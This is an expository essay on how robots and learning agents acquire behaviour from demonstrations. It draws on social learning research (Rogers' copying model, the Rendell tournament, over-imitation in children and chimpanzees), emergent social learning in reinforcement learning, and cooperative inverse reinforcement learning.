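A robot trained on recordings learns the habits of the people in them. SCAND, MuSoHu, Speedway and the recordings that Baghi and Dudek used all come wholly or partly from university campuses, where many of the pedestrians are presumably young and used to crowds. Nguyen and colleagues note that strangers are comfortable walking close together in some cultures and prefer to keep apart in others. They hope that researchers elsewhere will copy their helmet and record their own streets.

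Recording demonstrations in each city is a good way to handle differences in local custom, as long as the designer keeps the recordings separate. A policy that averaged two cities' customs would suit neither. But people within a city also differ, so the robot can't infer what the person in front of it prefers from the city alone.

Demonstrations can include habits that are not worth copying. If the people in a recording keep away from anyone who looks homeless, or expect women to step aside, a program that copies them faithfully will do the same. A designer can prevent much of this by withholding information about appearance. Chandra and colleagues' cost functions depend only on distances and effort, so a program that uses them can't treat two people differently because of their clothes, but it also can't allow more room for someone with a white cane. A program that learns from camera images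 could learn both behaviors.

The choice of demonstrators also matters. Everyone who wore the MuSoHu helmet was walking, and the recordings include 30 cases of taking the stairs. Someone in a wheelchair would have shown where the ramps are and how much room a wheeled vehicle needs to turn, which is closer to what most robots have to learn. Kim and Pineau (2016), whose work Baghi and Dudek review, learned a reward for moving a robotic wheelchair through crowds.

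Hand-written costs also favour somebody's norms, since a person has to choose the 1.2 metres. But anyone can read that number and object to it, which is harder with a learned reward. The choice of training recordings favours somebody's norms too. Nguyen and colleagues often recorded the same route three times, with the walker behaving casually, neutrally and as if in a rush. A company that wants fast deliveries has a reason to train its robots on the rushed recordings, and the pedestrians who would have to make way for the robots have no say in that choice.

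## When copying others pays if payoffs are unknown

The company that trains a delivery robot decides whose behaviour the robot copies, but nobody decides this for someone who has just moved to a city. The newcomer can see which roads other drivers take and where people cross the street, but hasn't been told which of these people know what they are doing.

Biologists and psychologists call this kind of learning "social learning". In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues define it as learning by observing or interacting with other individuals. The alternative is individual learning, such as trial and error. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that the expert is worth copying, while researchers who study social learning ask whether to copy at all, and if so, whom and what.

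*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) distinguishes imitation, in which the observer copies the actions, from emulation, in which the observer tries to reproduce the result by whatever means work. A newcomer who sees a neighbour reach the station through a car park could follow the same path, or learn only that the station is close and find another way there. Behaviour cloning is imitation in this sense, while inferring a reward and then planning with it is closer to emulation.

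### Copying can spread without helping anyone

Copying saves effort, so we might expect a population that copies to do better than one that doesn't. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that this doesn't follow. His model describes an imaginary species in a changing environment, but it works equally well for commuters:

- Two roads lead into town. Taking the right one is worth 2 points and taking the wrong one is worth 0.
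- Each night there is a 20% chance that the council changes its roadworks, after which either road is equally likely to be the right one.
- Some drivers check the traffic news every morning. This costs 0.5 points and always gives the right answer, so they average 1.5.
- The rest take whichever road a randomly chosen driver took the day before.

If the driver they copy had checked the news, the information is one day old. If that driver was also copying, it is older. Let $p$ be the share of drivers who copy and $u$ the nightly chance of a change. The information is $\tau$ days old with probability $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$, and nothing has changed since then with probability $(1-u)^\tau$. If something has changed, the information is no better than a guess, which is worth 1 point. Adding up all the possible ages gives an average payoff from copying of

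$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1 - p(1-u)}$$

| Share who copy | Payoff from checking | Payoff from copying | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Everybody | – | 1 | 1 |

If drivers switch to whichever method does better, copying spreads until three quarters of them copy. At that point everyone averages 1.5, the same as if nobody copied. The population would do better with about half the drivers copying, but then each driver who checks the news could gain by copying instead. A company that owns a whole fleet could avoid this by deciding how many of its cars copy.

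The result also holds in other settings. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* found it in populations with several age groups, and *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reproduced it in a game where agents look for good options while the payoffs keep changing.

This result depends on the copiers being uncritical. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* describes a better strategy, proposed by Enquist and colleagues, of copying first and learning individually if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose that every commuter did this and could turn back without losing points on finding the road blocked. Everyone would end up on the right road every day, so yesterday's choice would be right 90% of the time. Drivers would spend points on the traffic news on only one day in ten and average 1.95 points.

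Copying critically gets harder as a learner knows less about payoffs, because the learner must be able to recognise failure. A driver in a traffic jam knows that something has gone wrong, but a newcomer who copies a rude way of walking through a crowd may never find out that it is rude.

### The tournament

Rogers compared two simple strategies. To compare many more, Rendell and colleagues held a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. Contestants wrote strategies for agents living in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. A few of the behaviours paid well, most paid little, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent chose one of three moves:

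- **Innovate:** learn the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent didn't already know.
- **Observe:** see what one or more other agents are doing and roughly what it pays, with some chance of getting the behaviour or the payoff wrong.
- **Exploit:** use a known behaviour and collect its payoff.

Agents earned payoffs only when they played Exploit, so they earned nothing in rounds spent learning. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring with the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of each simulation.

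The 104 entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed all at once in a final. Scores in the first stage ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. Observe took no more rounds than Innovate but was less reliable, yet strategies that did more of their learning by observing scored much higher. The winner, called discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. Good strategies spent few rounds learning, and did much of that learning just after payoffs had fallen.

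Copying won the tournament because agents mostly used the best behaviour they knew, and so had already filtered out the bad ones. If the average payoff of all behaviours is 10, an agent that innovates can expect 10. With the tournament's payoff distribution, an agent that uses the best of three random behaviours it knows earns about 18, so an agent that copies it can also expect about 18, before allowing for copying errors and changes in payoffs. The copier can benefit without knowing the payoffs, but the demonstrator needs to know them to choose its best behaviour.

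The tournament is consistent with Rogers because a strategy could score well by displacing its rivals without raising the population's average payoff, as copying did among the commuters.

Its rules also leave out much of what makes traffic difficult. A given behaviour gave every agent the same payoff, however many others were using it. A real short cut gets slower as more drivers copy it, and a van driver may need a different road from a motorcyclist. At the narrow gap, copying the other driver never works, so a driver needs to copy someone who was in the same position, such as an earlier driver heading the same way.

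### Do people copy too much or too little?

If others will explore, each person has a reason to let them do it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes this as a free-rider problem, which in theory makes a group explore less than it should. Some experiments have found this effect, but the evidence is mixed.

In other experiments, people copy less than they should to maximise their payoffs. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several independent research groups have found this. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, 225 people took a 100-question quiz in which they could copy other participants' answers. Only 19 copied on more than half of the questions, and 68 never copied. Yet people who copied more tended to score higher when they could see how successful or how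 popular the others were.

Researchers have described at least 26 strategies for choosing when and whom to copy, including following the majority and following the successful. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people may learn which features of others' choices tend to lead to rewards, without needing a separate rule for each strategy. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) trained artificial agents to maximise their payoffs in a cooperative game, and the agents learned to copy behaviour that was common or successful among their neighbours. Both explanations depend on feedback about rewards, so a learner who never gets any can't find out whether following the majority leads to better results.

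### Copying steps that look useless

After choosing whom to copy, a learner must still decide which parts of the behaviour matter. Horner and Whiten studied this with 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. A demonstrator showed each of them how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt and pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing because a barrier blocked the stick. Then the demonstrator opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward.

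Half of each group started with an opaque box and half with a clear one, through which they could see the stick hit the barrier. The table shows the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

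The chimpanzees imitated when they couldn't see how the box worked and emulated when they could. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes, a behavior psychologists now call over-imitation. They did so even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room.

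Copying an unexplained step is often sensible. If the step takes one second and leaving out a necessary step wastes 20 seconds, it is worth copying when the chance that it matters is more than 5%. This explains why the chimpanzees copied the step with the opaque box, but the children who copied it with the clear box had better evidence that it was useless.

The children may not have understood what they saw. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* warns that a step that is obviously useless to the experimenter may not be obviously useless to the observer, even through a transparent box. Horner and Whiten think this explanation is unlikely, because other studies had found that children of this age could pick out irrelevant actions. They suggest that the children paid more attention to the demonstrator's actions and took them to be deliberate. In an earlier study by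 Want and Harris, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a useless action, and three-year-olds left it out.

Adults do the same. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a similar box in Edinburgh Zoo, where a researcher posing as a visitor opened it as people approached. Most of the children and most of the adults who then tried the box copied all the useless steps, unaware that they were in an experiment.

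Many customs look like useless steps. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives the examples of clinking glasses before drinking and bowing to greet someone. Someone who copied only the goal of drinking would skip the clinking and not learn the custom. Queuing is similar, since standing behind other people doesn't physically help someone reach a ticket counter. A robot that infers only the goal will skip the queue, as an ordinary path planner does. A robot that copies every action will join the queue, but will also copy the demonstrator's pause to check a phone.

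If the designer doesn't know why people take a step, keeping it is usually safer when it may be a custom and takes little time or effort. The case for keeping a step is weaker for a robot arm assembling a box, because the designer can test whether the box holds together without it.

### Programs that learn to watch experts

A reinforcement learning program can share a world with experts and learn nothing from them. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with the example of a novice that has to find a key and open a door to reach a goal. A common type of algorithm updates the policy in the direction

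$$\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that the novice collects after step $t$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the action more likely. If the novice watches an expert open the door but doesn't reach the goal itself, every $R_t$ is zero, and so is the update. The novice has seen the solution, but its policy is the same as before.

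Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the novice a second task, predicting what it would see next. To predict well near an expert, it has to learn something about what the expert will do. The novice never sees a list of the expert's actions, and nothing forces it to copy them.

One test of this uses a grid world called Goal Cycle, where an agent has to visit three identical-looking tiles repeatedly in a hidden order. The agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each later tile visited in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. After the first tile there are two possible orders, so a random guess at the next tile loses 0.25 points on average. A skilled agent can make up for that loss by remembering the order, but a beginner does better to stop after one tile. Agents also turn from red to blue as they earn rewards, which gives others a sign of who is doing well.

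The researchers trained the experts by starting with a low penalty and gradually raising it. Novices all stopped after one tile if they trained alone, even with the prediction task, or if they trained among experts without the prediction task. With both the experts and the prediction task, novices ended up doing better than the experts in most training runs, although some runs failed completely. The successful novices were free-riding, like Rogers' copiers. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once the expert had found the order. When wrong tiles carried no penalty, the novices didn't learn to rely on the experts.

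Novices that had learned to follow could also follow new experts in unfamiliar settings, including a cycle of four tiles and a maze. They did much better there than agents trained alone or by imitation learning. The imitation learners had learned to reproduce what the original experts did, so they had little reason to pay attention to the new ones. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of learning *how* to follow than of which method copies a given expert best.

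Some novices came to depend on experts. After long training with them, one stopped exploring whenever it was alone. Ndousse and colleagues took an earlier version of this agent and continued training it with experts present in only a quarter of the episodes. It then did well with or without experts, and when alone it did better than agents that had always trained alone.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) presents an agent that picks up demonstrated behaviour in a new task without changing the parameters of its neural network, whereas imitation learning would use the demonstrations to update them. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), DeepMind reports that the agent can infer and recall a route from a single human demonstration, although it never trained on human data. A robot with this ability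 could follow someone through an unfamiliar building once and then repeat the route alone.

These agents trained on a written reward, so they could learn when following others had helped. A robot in a crowd would lack that advantage. In Ndousse and colleagues' experiments, the experts also had the same goal as the novices and changed colour when they were succeeding. The researchers leave experts with different goals or no visible signs of success to future work.

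### Demonstrators who know they are being watched

The experts in Goal Cycle had no incentive to help the novices. A person showing a robot what to do has reason to help it, and may act differently as a result. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A good teacher would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

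"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Both therefore gain when the person teaches the robot what they want.

In the main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

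Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who thinks only about the current step makes two staples. From this, the robot can conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its best guess is the average of the remaining values, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

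| Person makes | Robot makes | Worth of the person's items | Worth of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50 | 51 |

Making one of each item loses the person 0.02 points, but it shows the robot that the two items are almost equally valuable, which gains the person 4.1 points from what the robot does next. Making one of each is the better demonstration when $51 > 92(1-\theta)$ and $51 > 92\theta$, which holds for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

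In this example, teaching adds only about 0.27 points to an average total of 69 over all possible values of $\theta$, because most people's preferences are strong enough for an ordinary demonstration to reveal what the robot needs to know. Teaching helps most when the best action would hide something that matters later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations on a grid with rewards in several places, using 500 random reward functions. In one example, the expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations made better choices, even though they used standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the demonstrator isn't teaching. But a program produced both kinds of demonstration,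 so the experiment doesn't show how well people teach.

The best results also require the person and the robot to interpret each other correctly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how the two would come to do so. A robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson could infer too much, for example that a driver who takes a detour to buy milk is warning it about the main road. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to compute solutions, which also allows for people who don't choose perfectly. In the larger problems solved this way, the person taught, the robot treated the behaviour as teaching, and the person did better as a result.

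In both papers, the robot and the one person it serves share a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the model to a robot that serves several people with competing aims, but those people might have a reason to mislead it. A driver who knows that a fleet of cars is learning from local traffic could push in more often than usual so that the cars learn to expect it and give way. He would accept a few awkward drives now for an easier commute later, much as the person in the office gives up 0.02 points.
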